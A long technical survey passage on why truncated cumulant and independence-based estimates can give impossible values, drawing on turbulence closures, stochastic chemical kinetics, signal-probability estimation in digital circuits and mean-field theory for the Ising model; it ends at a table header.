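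Wu and colleagues describe the low-order cumulants of a network's activations as a series expansion about a Gaussian. In a wide random network of width $n$, the covariances between different neurons are typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so terms with high powers of them are negligible. Statisticians use a similar expansion, the Edgeworth series, to correct a Gaussian density with a few cumulants. Truncating this series can make the density negative in places. *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* notes that restoring positivity brings back higher-order correlations, as the theorem suggests.

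### Negative energy in turbulence

Fluid dynamicists ran into negative squares long before anyone applied these methods to circuits. In the equations for a turbulent fluid, the rate of change of an average product of two velocities depends on average products of three, which depend on average products of four, and so on. A closure ends this hierarchy by expressing a higher average in terms of lower ones. The quasi-normal closure, which Mikhail Millionshchikov introduced in 1941, computes average products of four velocities from average products of two as if the velocities were Gaussian, which sets the fourth cumulant to zero. The closure must keep the third cumulant because the rate at which turbulence dissipates energy is proportional to the skewness of velocity differences, as *Optimal thermalization in a shell model of homogeneous turbulence* (2015) explains.

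Kraichnan was the first to point out that such closures can violate basic inequalities of probability, according to *Robert H. Kraichnan* (Eyink and Frisch, 2010). Yoshimitsu Ogura then showed in 1963 that the quasi-normal closure can give a negative energy spectrum. The spectrum measures how much kinetic energy the fluid has at each length scale. It is an average of squared velocities, so it cannot be negative. In Ogura's calculation, freely decaying turbulence started with a valid spectrum but later developed negative energy. The effect was worse at higher Reynolds numbers, where viscosity matters less, as *Investigation of the transfer and dissipation of energy in isotropic turbulence* (2013) recounts.

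Steven Orszag attributed the failure to correlations that last too long. In the quasi-normal equations only viscosity damps them, but in a real fluid the interactions between eddies destroy them sooner. His repair adds an eddy-damping term and removes the dependence on the flow's earlier history. *Statistical Dynamics and Subgrid Modelling of Turbulence* (2024) credits it with keeping the results physically possible for three-dimensional turbulence that is the same in every direction. Researchers tune a constant in the repair to match experiments or simulations. The repair doesn't always work. *Optimal thermalization in a shell model of homogeneous turbulence* mentions counterexamples in two or fewer dimensions, and *Markovian inhomogeneous closures for Rossby waves and turbulence over topography* (2018) reports that closures of this type may fail for turbulence with waves and a preferred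 direction.

Kraichnan's direct interaction approximation (1958) can never imply negative energy. Its equations turned out to be exact for another system, in which many copies of the fluid equations interact through random coefficients, so its averages belong to an actual random process. But the approximation is still inaccurate. For fluctuations of wavenumber $k$, it predicts an energy proportional to $k^{-3/2}$ instead of the $k^{-5/3}$ of Andrey Kolmogorov's standard theory. Eyink and Frisch explain that the error comes from how the approximation treats the effect of large eddies on small ones.

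### Negative variances in chemical kinetics

In a small volume such as a cell, the number of molecules of each chemical fluctuates randomly. If two molecules can react with each other, the equation for each moment of these numbers includes a higher moment, as in turbulence. In *Validity conditions for moment closure approximations in stochastic chemical kinetics*, Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2014) tested the closure that sets every cumulant above a chosen order to zero. They compared its results with exact stochastic simulations, a form of Monte Carlo sampling.

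In one of their models, a cell makes a protein in bursts of 20 molecules on average, and the proteins remove each other in pairs. The real system settles into a stable distribution at every production rate. The order-2 closure settles from every starting point only if the cell contains at least about 26 proteins on average. At lower production rates, some or all of its solutions diverge. The order-3 closure can settle into a steady state with a negative variance. These limits matter because a cell may contain only a few molecules of a given protein.

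The table shows where the closure gave physically possible results in this model and two others. In the feedback model, a protein switches off its own gene. The bistable model is a reaction with two stable states if one ignores random fluctuations.

| Highest order kept | Burst model: mean proteins needed | Feedback model: mean proteins needed | Bistable model: valid volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 3.3 | 3.3 to 147 |
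| 3 | 31 | 5.2 | 2.1 to 346 |
| 4 | 61 | 6.3 | 2.8 to 530 |
| 5 | 75 | 6.9 | 5.6 to 707 |

In the burst model, higher-order closures gave more accurate means where they worked, but they needed more molecules to work. In the bistable model, the valid range widened with each order. Above that range, the closure predicted two long-run averages depending on the starting point, whereas the real system has only one. Both answers looked physically possible, so a check for negative numbers would have missed the error. Schnoerr and colleagues recommend comparing the results with those of higher orders.

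Other work also shows that these methods can fail for small systems. *A variational approach to moment-closure approximations* (2017) reports that the zero-cumulant closure had negligible error in a reaction system of size 10 but diverged at size 1. *Checking the validity of truncating the cumulant hierarchy description* (2013) notes that truncation succeeds for arrays of coupled noisy units in the limit of infinitely many units, but finds that it can contradict exact results for small arrays.

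### Clipping the estimate

The simplest repair is to replace a negative estimate with 0 when the quantity is known to be a sum of squares. This always reduces the error of that one estimate, because the true value is at least 0. For the three gates that can never be 1 together, it gives the exact answer.

Christiano and colleagues still find clipping highly unsatisfying. It throws away the information behind the estimate and returns a value at the very edge of what is possible. It can also break linearity, meaning that the estimate for a sum no longer equals the sum of the estimates. For example, it is always true that

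$$(X-2Y+Z)^2+(X+2Y+Z)^2=2(X+Z)^2+8Y^2.$$

With the covariances given earlier and the missing one set to 0, the estimates for the two squares on the left are $-1.2$ and 13.2. They add up to 12, which matches the right side. Clipping $-1.2$ to 0 raises the left side to 13.2.

Another option is to disregard the covariances that led to the negative estimate. Christiano and colleagues reject this too, because those covariances are real evidence. If $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ have mean 0, and the pairs $A,B$ and $C,D$ each have covariance 1, that is a good reason to expect $\mathbb{E}[ABCD]$ to be about 1. Returning 0 would mean ignoring this evidence, and they see no obvious point at which an estimator that did so would stop ignoring evidence.

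### Tracking every pair

Computing all the covariances prevents the failures caused by missing ones. The Gaussian product rules give the exact covariances that a new node would have if the earlier nodes were jointly Gaussian. So if the earlier covariances are consistent with one another, they stay consistent when the new ones are added, and no weighted sum of nodes can have a negative variance.

But it is slower than the sparse method, and the guarantee covers only squares of weighted sums. On the circuit with three incompatible gates, full covariance propagation doesn't find the gates' exact covariances, and it estimates the probability that all three are 1 as $-1/64$.

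### Maximum entropy

Instead of setting a missing covariance to zero, an estimator can choose the maximum entropy distribution that agrees with the known ones. When we know only the covariances of $X$ with $Y$ and of $Y$ with $Z$, this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=0.81,$$

and the estimate for the average of $(X-2Y+Z)^2$ rises from $-1.2$ to 0.42. In the chain of five, variables that are $k$ places apart get covariance $0.9^k$, and the estimated variance rises from $-2.2$ to about 1.06. For the chain of 1,000 it is about 53, instead of $-798$. These estimates can't be negative, since they come from an actual Gaussian distribution. If the known pairs form a chain or a tree, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this fast method extends to other patterns.

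Maximum entropy does not solve the problem for higher cumulants. When the variance is 1 and the fourth cumulant is 100, no distribution has the maximum entropy. Start with a standard Gaussian, and give the variable a tiny extra probability $\varepsilon$ of landing close to $\pm(100/\varepsilon)^{1/4}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the variance approaches 1, the fourth cumulant approaches 100, and the entropy approaches that of the Gaussian. No distribution with these cumulants reaches that entropy, because only the Gaussian does, and its fourth cumulant is 0. The sixth cumulant grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so maximum entropy gives no usable guess for it.

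In other cases the maximum entropy distribution exists but is hard to compute. For example, suppose we know the joint distribution of each set of five variables out of six. The maximum entropy distribution consistent with these gives a definite estimate for the average product of all six, but Christiano and colleagues know of no way to approximate this estimate in polynomial time.

### Sum-of-squares constraints

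A sum-of-squares proof shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that respects all such proofs, and they think finding one would be a major step toward formalizing the presumption of independence. Computers can already check part of this condition using a matrix. The matrix has one row and one column for each product of variables up to some degree, and each entry is the estimated average of its row's product times its column's product. If the matrix is positive semidefinite, the square of any weighted sum of these products has a non-negative estimate.

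This condition excludes impossible values, but an estimator still needs a default rule for choosing among the rest. The condition allows any covariance from 0.62 to 1 in the three-variable example, and any sixth cumulant from 9,094 upward in the single-variable one. The matrix can also be very large, with about 168 million rows for 1,000 nodes and products of up to three of them. With several variables, impossible estimates may still pass this test, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

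### The permanent as a test case

Christiano and colleagues propose the permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix as a test for any repair. The permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix $A$ is

$$\mathrm{perm}(A)=\sum_\sigma\prod_{i=1}^nA_{i\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the permutations of $1,\ldots,n$. This is the formula for the determinant without the minus signs. If $A$ is positive semidefinite, as every covariance matrix is, the permanent is a sum of squares and can't be negative.

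A heuristic argument can supply a list of permutations. The estimator then adds up their terms and treats the others as zero, which can easily give a negative number. For example, the $3\times3$ matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $-1/2$ everywhere else has permanent $1+3/4-1/4=3/2$. But if the list contains only the two permutations that move all three indices, each contributes $-1/8$ and the estimate is $-1/4$.

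The same difficulty arises in cumulant propagation when a circuit multiplies $n$ Gaussian variables with covariance matrix $A$ and squares the result. The average of the square is the sum that defines the permanent of $A$, with each term multiplied by $2^{n-c}$, where $c$ is the number of cycles in the permutation. (The 2022 paper has $2^c$, which would make the average twice the variance when $n=1$.) Tracking certain sets of cumulants amounts to including only some of these terms.

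Christiano and colleagues know of a better estimator when the listed permutations all commute, meaning that applying any two in either order gives the same result. In that case, they can construct random variables whose pairwise correlations are the terms of the sum, and use maximum entropy to fill in the rest. They don't know how to extend this to an arbitrary list.

Since 2022, mathematicians have largely settled the related question of how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the permanent from the matrix alone. The best method Christiano and colleagues could cite, from *Simply Exponential Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2017), guarantees an answer within a factor of about $4.84^n$. Ebrahimnejad, Nagda and Oveis Gharan (2024), in *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices*, showed that guaranteeing any factor smaller than about $1.78^n$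 is NP-hard. Anari and Ebrahimnejad (2026) essentially reached this limit in *Optimal $e^{(\gamma+o(1))n}$-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices*. They obtained the proof from the language model GPT 5.5 Pro and checked it themselves. For $n=10$, the guaranteed factor falls from about 7 million to about 320.

Their method uses the fact that the permanent equals the average squared size of a product of $n$ complex Gaussian variables. It looks for another Gaussian distribution that makes this product large while staying close to the original in relative entropy. The resulting estimate is never negative, whereas partial sums can be. But the method has no way to use a list of permutations that someone has pointed out, so the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed remains open.

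## Evidence from digital logic: signal probabilities and paths that split and rejoin

Chip engineers have estimated the average outputs of circuits since the 1970s. They call the average value of a wire its signal probability, meaning the probability that it carries a 1 when the input bits are random. They use it to test chips and to predict how much power a chip will use.

One way to test a chip is to feed it random input patterns and compare its outputs with those of a chip known to be good. The number of patterns needed depends on the detection probability of each possible fault, which is the chance that one random pattern exposes it. A 95% chance of catching a fault takes about 300 patterns if its detection probability is 0.01, and about 3,000 if it is 0.001. Detection probabilities reduce to signal probabilities, because an engineer can add a gate to the circuit model that outputs 1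 exactly when the fault shows.

Power analysis depends on how often each wire switches, since switching uses energy. If successive inputs are independent, a wire with signal probability $p$ changes value with probability $2p(1-p)$ in each clock cycle.

### Where the independence rules are exact

The fastest method, mean propagation, makes one pass through the circuit and treats the inputs of every gate as independent. The result is exact if the circuit is a tree, in which each signal feeds only one gate. The two inputs of any gate then depend on different input bits, so they are independent.

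Agrawal and Agrawal (1975), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Random Test Generation Method for Irredundant Combinational Logic Networks*, studied trees of identical NAND gates, which output 0 only when all their inputs are 1. Their estimates of how many random patterns a test needs depended on the number of levels and the number of inputs per gate. The independence rule suggests why depth matters. With two inputs per gate, each level turns $p$ into $1-p^2$. Starting from 1/2, the signal probability goes to 3/4, then 7/16, and swings more widely at each level. After ten levels, random patterns produce a 1 at the output only about 2% of the time.

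In most circuits, some signals feed several gates. Engineers call this fan-out, and the wire where the signal splits is the stem. Fan-out causes no problem if the branches stay apart. If they meet again at a later gate, the circuit has reconvergent fan-out, and that gate's inputs may be dependent.

A small example is

$$F=(a\text{ AND }b)\text{ OR }(a\text{ AND }c),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair bits. Each AND gate has probability 1/4, so the OR rule gives $1-(3/4)^2=7/16$. But $F$ is 1 only when $a$ is 1 and at least one of $b$ and $c$ is 1, so the true probability is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=3/8$. The estimate is about as accurate as an average of 60 samples.

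Tracking one covariance corrects it. Both AND gates are 1 with probability 1/8, so their covariance is $1/8-1/16=1/16$. Since OR is $x+y-xy$, the corrected estimate is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14-\left(\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{16}\right)=\tfrac38.$$

Conditioning on the stem also gives the correct probability. If $a=0$, then $F=0$. If $a=1$, then $F$ is $b$ OR $c$, which has probability 3/4 of being 1. The average of the two cases is 3/8. The same problem explains the estimate of 30/64 instead of 2/8 for the earlier circuit from Christiano and colleagues.

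### Exact methods

Parker and McCluskey (1975), in *Probabilistic Treatment of General Combinational Networks*, showed how to calculate the exact probability for any circuit without feedback or memory. Their method applies the independence rules to symbols instead of numbers. For $F$, the rules give

$$p_ap_b+p_ap_c-p_a^2p_bp_c.$$

The square appears because $a$ reaches the OR gate along two paths. A bit multiplied by itself is the same bit, so the method replaces $p_a^2$, and any higher power of $p_a$, with $p_a$. Engineers call this exponent suppression. Setting each probability to 1/2 gives $1/4+1/4-1/8=3/8$. Bits are easier to handle than real numbers because the repeated factors that caused trouble for Algorithm 1 disappear.

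The symbols stand for the stems and the input bits. An expression in $k$ symbols can have up to $2^k$ terms, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of stems.

A binary decision diagram is another way to compute the probability exactly. It represents a function as a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time, and it stores any repeated part of the flowchart only once. The diagram for $F$ tests $a$ first. If $a=0$, the output is 0. Otherwise the diagram tests $b$, and the output is 1 if $b=1$ and $c$ if $b=0$. Averaging the two branches at each test, from the bottom up, gives probabilities of 1/2 at $c$, 3/4 at $b$ and 3/8 at $a$. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which can itself be exponential in the number of inputs, as is well known for multiplication. Parity has a small diagram, even though methods based on low-order correlations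 fail on it.

### What the hardness of counting rules out

No known exact method is fast for every circuit, and probably none exists, because computing a signal probability is equivalent to a hard counting problem. If a circuit has $n$ fair input bits, its signal probability times $2^n$ is the number of inputs that make it output 1. Counting these inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In *PROTEST*, Wunderlich (1985) cites his own proof that computing signal probabilities is NP-hard. Even deciding whether the probability is above 0 is NP-hard, because this is the satisfiability problem.

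This also rules out some approximations. A fast algorithm that always came within a factor of two of the true probability would output 0 exactly when that probability is 0, so it would solve satisfiability. Unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no fast method can guarantee a given relative error for every circuit.

Guaranteeing a small absolute error is much easier. With 10,000 random patterns, the typical error is at most 0.005, whatever the size of the circuit. Some circuits, such as trees and circuits with few stems, also allow fast exact answers, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Relative error can sometimes be controlled even when exact counting is hard. Exact counting is #P-complete for formulas that are an OR of ANDs, like $F$, but a sampling method due to Richard Karp and Michael Luby estimates their probabilities to within any chosen percentage in polynomial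 time.

### Bounds from cutting branches

An engineer choosing the length of a test may prefer a guaranteed range to a single estimate. If the estimated detection probability is too high, the test will be too short, and using a lower bound instead avoids that risk.

Savir, Ditlow and Bardell produced such ranges with the cutting algorithm. It cuts enough reconvergent branches to turn the circuit into a tree, assigns each cut branch the probability range 0 to 1, and carries the ranges forward. They could not prove that the algorithm always gave correct results, but Markowsky (1987) did so in *Bounding Signal Probabilities in Combinational Circuits*.

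In $F$, we can cut the branch from $a$ to the second AND gate and give it an unknown probability $q$. The output probability is then

$$1-\tfrac34\left(1-\tfrac q2\right)=\tfrac14+\tfrac38q,$$

which lies between 1/4 and 5/8. The true answer corresponds to $q=1/3$. The second AND gate affects the output only when the first is 0, and in those cases $a$ is 1 one third of the time. The independence estimate corresponds to $q=1/2$. It always lies inside the range, however inaccurate it is, because it amounts to giving each cut branch the estimated probability of its stem. So the range can't reveal that the independence estimate is wrong.

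The range is often wide. *Restricted range cutting algorithm* (1983) narrows it by checking whether the paths from a stem invert the signal an odd or an even number of times. If the stem has probability $g$, the cut branch can sometimes range from 0 to $g$, or from $g$ to 1. In $F$ neither path inverts the signal, and $q$ can't exceed 1/2, so the upper bound falls from 5/8 to 7/16.

Savir (1990), in *Improved cutting algorithm*, combined cutting with the method of Parker and McCluskey by cutting some branches and keeping symbols for the remaining stems. Savir worked through a circuit with two stems, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The table adds the independence estimate for the same circuit.

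| Treatment of the circuit | Output probability |
|---|---|
| Independence at every gate | 0.615 |
| One branch of each stem cut | 0.484 to 1 |
| Only a branch of $p_2$ cut | 0.484 to 0.969 |
| Only a branch of $p_1$ cut | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| No branches cut | 0.594 (exact) |

Cutting branch $p_1$ gives a range about a sixteenth as wide as cutting branch $p_2$. The independence estimate is off by only 0.021, about the error expected from 520 samples, but nobody could know that from the estimate alone.

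For an XOR gate built from four NAND gates, the best range cutting can find is 0 to 1, which gives no information. Keeping one symbol raises the lower bound to 1/4, while the true probability is 1/2. For one fault in another of Savir's circuits, every possible set of cuts gives a lower bound of 0 on the detection probability, so the bounds can't guarantee that a test will catch the fault, however long the test is. Making one fewer cut and keeping one symbol raises the lower bound to 3/16, the exact probability of detecting the fault along the path he chose.

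The computation required by the combined method ranges from quadratic in the size of the circuit to exponential, depending on how many symbols the engineer keeps. Savir reports that keeping even a few symbols greatly improves the accuracy. He supports this with worked examples on small circuits but gives no error figures for large ones.

### Conditioning on a few stems

Conditioning on every stem in a large circuit is impractical, since even 30 stems have about a billion combinations of values. A program called PREDICT reduces the work by dividing the circuit into "supergates", each large enough to contain a region where paths split and rejoin. The supergates interact only through independent signals, so PREDICT can enumerate the cases for each one separately. This still takes a lot of computation when a single supergate contains many stems.

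Wunderlich's program PROTEST limits the number of stems instead. Suppose an AND gate has inputs $X$ and $Y$. PROTEST looks for joining points, which are wires that branch toward both $X$ and $Y$. If $v$ runs over all the combinations of values that the joining points can take, then

$$P(X=Y=1)=\sum_vP(v)\,P(X=1\mid v)\,P(Y=1\mid v).$$

With $k$ joining points, this sum has $2^k$ terms. In the published tests, PROTEST used at most four joining points, or 16 terms, and treated the other joining points as if they caused no dependence.

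To choose which joining points to keep, PROTEST estimates how much error each would cause if left out. For a joining point $s$, this is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,s)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

In $F$, each AND gate has covariance 1/8 with $a$, and $a$ has variance 1/4. The formula gives $(1/8)^2/(1/4)=1/16$, which is the covariance that the independence rule left out. Maximum entropy gave the same formula for a missing covariance in a chain. When $s$ is a bit, the formula is exact if $X$ and $Y$ are independent for each value of $s$.

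Wunderlich compared PROTEST's fault detection probabilities with simulation on two circuits. The first was the SN74181, a standard arithmetic chip. The second, MULT, computes $A+B+C\cdot D$ for 8-bit numbers and is equivalent to 1,568 gates.

| Circuit | Average error | Largest error | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN74181 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| MULT | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

These errors are large by the standard of sampling. For a probability near 1/2, about 100 random patterns give an average error of 0.04, and 13 give 0.11. But PROTEST's errors combine errors in the signal probabilities with errors from its simple model of how a fault's effect travels to an output. That model ignored the possibility that the effect travels along several paths at once. According to Wunderlich, this is why most of the estimates for MULT were too low.

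The estimates were still useful for planning tests. PROTEST calculated test lengths of 212 patterns for the SN74181 and 962 for MULT, and several random test sets of those lengths detected at least 99.9% of the faults in simulation. PROTEST analyzed a circuit with 47,936 transistors in 41 seconds on a computer of the time.

PROTEST could also choose better input probabilities than 1/2. In a comparator for 24-bit words, if every bit is a fair coin flip, two random words agree about once in 17 million patterns, so a test would almost never check what happens when they are equal. If every bit is 1 with probability 0.9, they agree about once in 117. PROTEST chose probabilities between 0.88 and 0.94 for most of the comparator's inputs. For a 16-bit divider, 12,000 fair random patterns caught 77.2% of the faults in simulation, and 12,000 patterns with PROTEST's probabilities caught 99.7%. Fairly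 inaccurate probability estimates are enough for this kind of improvement, because the program only has to find which faults are hard to detect and which changes make them easier to detect.

Power analysts use distance to set a similar limit. Costa, Monteiro and Devadas (1997), in *Switching activity estimation using limited depth reconvergent path analysis*, extended Parker and McCluskey's method to wires that change value over time. Their program tracks correlations between signals only over a chosen number of logic levels. *A technique for estimating signal activity in logic circuits* does much the same using small decision diagrams, each covering a chosen number of levels of reconvergent fan-out. Covering more levels makes both methods more accurate but slower. Both assume that distant splits cause little dependence, which can fail when a stem's branches meet again after many levels.

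Tracking the joint distribution of each cluster of wires can give very accurate estimates. Researchers rewrote standard benchmark circuits as Bayesian networks, which record how each variable depends on a few others. They reported an average error of 0.002 in switching activity and an average running time of about four seconds. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. The same problem arises in belief propagation when the graph has loops.

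### One correlation for every pair of wires

Engineers have also tracked pairwise correlations directly, as covariance propagation does. In 1989 Ercolani and colleagues proposed a method that stores a correlation coefficient for each pair of wires,

$$C_{XY}=\frac{P(X=Y=1)}{P(X=1)\,P(Y=1)}.$$

The coefficient equals 1 if the wires are independent and 0 if they are never both 1. In $F$, the two AND gates have a coefficient of $(1/8)/(1/16)=2$. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of wires.

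As with covariances, the difficulty comes with three or more wires. The method approximates their joint probability by multiplying in the coefficient of every pair:

$$P(X=Y=Z=1)\approx P(X=1)\,P(Y=1)\,P(Z=1)\,C_{XY}C_{XZ}C_{YZ}.$$

This default differs from setting the third cumulant to zero, and it does better on two earlier examples. For the three AND gates that share the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each coefficient is 2, so the estimate is $(1/4)^3\cdot2^3=1/8$, which is exact. Setting the third cumulant to zero gave 1/16. For the three gates that can never be 1 together, the coefficients are 0, so the estimate is correctly 0. Setting the third cumulant to zero gave $-1/32$, which is impossible for a probability.

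Multiplying coefficients never gives a negative probability, but it can give one above 1. For three copies of the same fair bit, each of the three pairs has a coefficient of 2, so the estimated probability that all three bits are 1 is $(1/2)^3\cdot2^3=1$ instead of 1/2. Four copies have six pairs, and the estimate is $(1/2)^4\cdot2^6=4$. The multiplicative rule therefore also needs a correction when many signals are strongly correlated.

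*Testability Measures in Pseudorandom Testing* (Ercolani, Favalli and colleagues, 1992) later presented two methods for calculating fault detection probabilities while accounting for the correlations caused by multiple reconvergent paths. The paper reports that both methods compared favorably with existing procedures on benchmark circuits.

### Learned predictors

Some researchers now train neural networks to predict signal probabilities from the wiring. *DeepGate* (2021) first rewrites each circuit using only AND gates and inverters. A graph neural network then computes a vector for each gate from the structure of the circuit around that gate. The researchers trained the network on small pieces of circuits and report accurate predictions on much larger ones. They suggested power estimation as a future use, since it depends directly on signal probabilities.

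The training labels come from sampling. *OpenLS-DGF* (2024), a system for producing circuit datasets, runs each circuit on random inputs and labels every gate with the fraction of runs in which it was 1. The network is then trained to minimize its average prediction error, the same measure that *DeepGate* uses. Sampling is needed only for training. Afterwards, the network can estimate the probability that each gate in a new circuit is 1 without simulating the circuit.

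This measure of error is insensitive to rare events. If a gate is 1 once in a million patterns, sampling will usually label it 0, and a network that always predicts 0 for such gates will have almost no error. But a fault that can be detected only when that gate is 1 would need about three million patterns for a 95% chance of detection, and a prediction of 0 doesn't distinguish it from a fault that needs three billion.

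A learned predictor also doesn't list the correlations it used. An engineer who distrusts an estimate from PROTEST or the cutting algorithm can condition on another stem or restore a cut branch and see how the answer changes. The usual way to check a trained network's estimate is to simulate the circuit.

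## Evidence from statistical physics: mean-field theory and its systematic corrections

Signals in a circuit travel one way, from the inputs to the output, but neighboring atoms in a magnet influence each other, so there is no first atom from which to start the calculation. Here too, physicists estimate averages by ignoring correlations. They have also worked out a series of corrections to this estimate, and for some systems mathematicians have proved when the later terms can safely be dropped.

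### The Ising model

The Ising model describes a magnet as $N$ spins $s_i$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A coupling $J_{ij}$ says how strongly spins $i$ and $j$ tend to agree (or to disagree, if it is negative), and a field $h_i$ pushes spin $i$ up or down. A configuration $s$ has probability

$$P(s)=\frac1Z\exp\Big[\beta\Big(\sum_i h_is_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big)\Big].$$

The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$ all $2^N$ configurations are equally likely, and the fields and couplings matter more as $\beta$ grows. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all configurations.

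The magnetization of a spin is its average, $m_i=\mathbb{E}[s_i]$. Physicists usually work with $\ln Z$ because its derivatives with respect to the $\beta h_i$ are the cumulants of the spins. The first derivatives are the magnetizations and the second derivatives are the covariances. We can therefore estimate all of these cumulants from a good approximation to $\ln Z$ for all fields.

### Naive mean field

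If we knew all the other spins, spin $i$ would feel a total field of $h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j$, and its average would be the hyperbolic tangent of $\beta$ times that field. Averaging over the other spins gives an exact identity,

$$m_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tanh\Big(\beta\big(h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Naive mean field moves the average inside the tanh:

$$m_i=\tanh\Big(\beta\big(h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j\big)\Big).$$

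In mean-field theory, each spin responds only to the average of the others. This gives $N$ simultaneous equations for the magnetizations, which people usually solve by guessing values and substituting repeatedly until they stop changing.

Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, derive the same equations from the presumption of independence. They consider only distributions in which all the spins are independent, so that $\mathbb{E}[s_is_j]=m_im_j$, and look for the one closest to the true distribution in relative entropy. This amounts to maximizing

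$$\sum_iS(m_i)+\beta\sum_ih_im_i+\beta\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}m_im_j,$$

where $S(m)$ is the entropy of a single spin with average $m$. The maximum is never above the true $\ln Z$. Since the answer comes from an actual distribution, naive mean field never gives a negative average for a square, as truncated cumulants can. It can still be badly wrong.

### Two spins

Take two spins with no fields and a positive coupling $J$, and let $x=\beta J$. Two of the four configurations have the spins agreeing and two have them disagreeing, so

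$$Z=2e^x+2e^{-x}=4\cosh x,\qquad \ln Z=\ln4+\ln\cosh x.$$

Uncoupled spins would give $\ln 4$, so the exact correction is $\ln\cosh x$. Flipping both spins doesn't change a configuration's probability, so both magnetizations are 0 for every $x$.

Naive mean field gives $m=\tanh(xm)$. When $x$ is at most 1, the only solution is $m=0$. This is the correct magnetization, but it gives an estimated correction to $\ln 4$ of 0. When $x$ exceeds 1, two more solutions appear. At $x=2$ they are $m=\pm0.957$, and both give an estimated correction of 0.653. The true correction is 1.325, so these solutions estimate $\ln Z$ better than $m=0$ does, even though their magnetizations are wrong.

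At $x=2$, the two spins agree 98% of the time and are equally likely to be both up or both down. Independent spins can't reproduce this, so the best independent approximation describes only one of the two cases. That would be a sensible description of a very large magnet, which stays up or down for a very long time, but it is an error for two spins.

### The reaction term

In 1977 David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer (TAP) corrected naive mean field for an effect that it counts twice. Spin $i$ adds $J_{ij}m_i$ to the average field on its neighbor $j$. This changes $m_j$ by about $\beta(1-m_j^2)J_{ij}m_i$, since the variance of $s_j$ is $1-m_j^2$ and a spin's average responds to a field in proportion to its variance. Naive mean field then multiplies $m_j$ by $J_{ij}$ and treats the result as an outside influence on spin $i$. But part of it, $\beta J_{ij}^2(1-m_j^2)m_i$, is spin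 $i$'s own influence returning through its neighbor. The TAP equations subtract this part for every neighbor:

$$m_i=\tanh\Big(\beta\Big[h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-\beta m_i\sum_jJ_{ij}^2(1-m_j^2)\Big]\Big).$$

Physicists call the subtracted sum the reaction term, or the Onsager term. The term contains $J_{ij}^2$, so the returning influence reinforces the spin's own direction whether the coupling is positive or negative.

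The cavity method shows why only the reaction term needs subtracting when there are many weak couplings. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (2026) uses this method to derive the TAP equations by adding a spin $s_0$ to a system of $N$ spins. Without $s_0$, the field $h$ at its site is a sum of many small terms. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $M$ and variance $V$, the relative weight of each value of $s_0$ is the average of $e^{\beta s_0h}$, which is $e^{\beta s_0M+\beta^2V/2}$. The factor $e^{\beta^2V/2}$ is the same for $s_0=+1$ and $s_0=-1$, so it cancels, and the magnetization is exactly $\tanh(\beta M)$. But $M$ depends on the neighbors' magnetizations without $s_0$. Using their actual magnetizations instead requires subtracting the change that $s_0$ causes, which gives the reaction term.

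The derivation sets the field's third and higher cumulants to zero, as covariance propagation does. This is reasonable here because, if each of the $N$ couplings has size about $1/\sqrt N$ and the other spins are nearly independent, the field's variance stays about the same as $N$ grows, while its third cumulant shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

For the pair of spins at $x=2$, the TAP equations have only the correct solution, $m=0$. The false magnetization returns once $x$ exceeds about 2.5, as one might expect with only one neighbor and strong coupling.

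### Plefka's expansion

In 1982 Timm Plefka showed that naive mean field and TAP are the first two approximations in a single series. He multiplied the couplings by a parameter, expanded in powers of that parameter while adjusting the fields to keep the magnetizations fixed, and then set the parameter to 1. The result is

$$\begin{aligned}\Gamma(m)={}&\sum_iS(m_i)+\beta\sum_ih_im_i+\beta\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}m_im_j\\&+\frac{\beta^2}2\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}^2(1-m_i^2)(1-m_j^2)+\cdots\end{aligned}$$

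The estimate of $\ln Z$ is the value of $\Gamma$ at magnetizations where its derivatives are zero. Stopping the expansion at first order gives naive mean field, or TAP if the second-order term is included. *Boltzmann Machine Learning Using Mean Field Theory* works through both. The first-order term is the average of the interaction when the spins are independent. The second-order term is half the interaction's variance, after removing the part that would only shift the magnetizations.

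Georges and Yedidia developed a systematic way to find later terms in 1991. If $v_i=1-m_i^2$ is the variance of spin $i$, the third-order terms that Nguyen and colleagues give become

$$\beta^3\Big[\tfrac23\sum_{i<j}v_iv_j\,m_im_j\,J_{ij}^3+\sum_{i<j<k}v_iv_jv_k\,J_{ij}J_{ik}J_{jk}\Big].$$

The first sum depends on the skewness of the two spins in each pair, and the second depends on closed loops of three spins. Dropping all the loop terms and summing the single-pair terms at every order gives the Bethe approximation.

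For the two-spin example, with both magnetizations at 0, the series is

$$\ln\cosh x=\frac{x^2}2-\frac{x^4}{12}+\frac{x^6}{45}-\frac{17x^8}{2520}+\cdots$$

| Last order kept | $x=0.5$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
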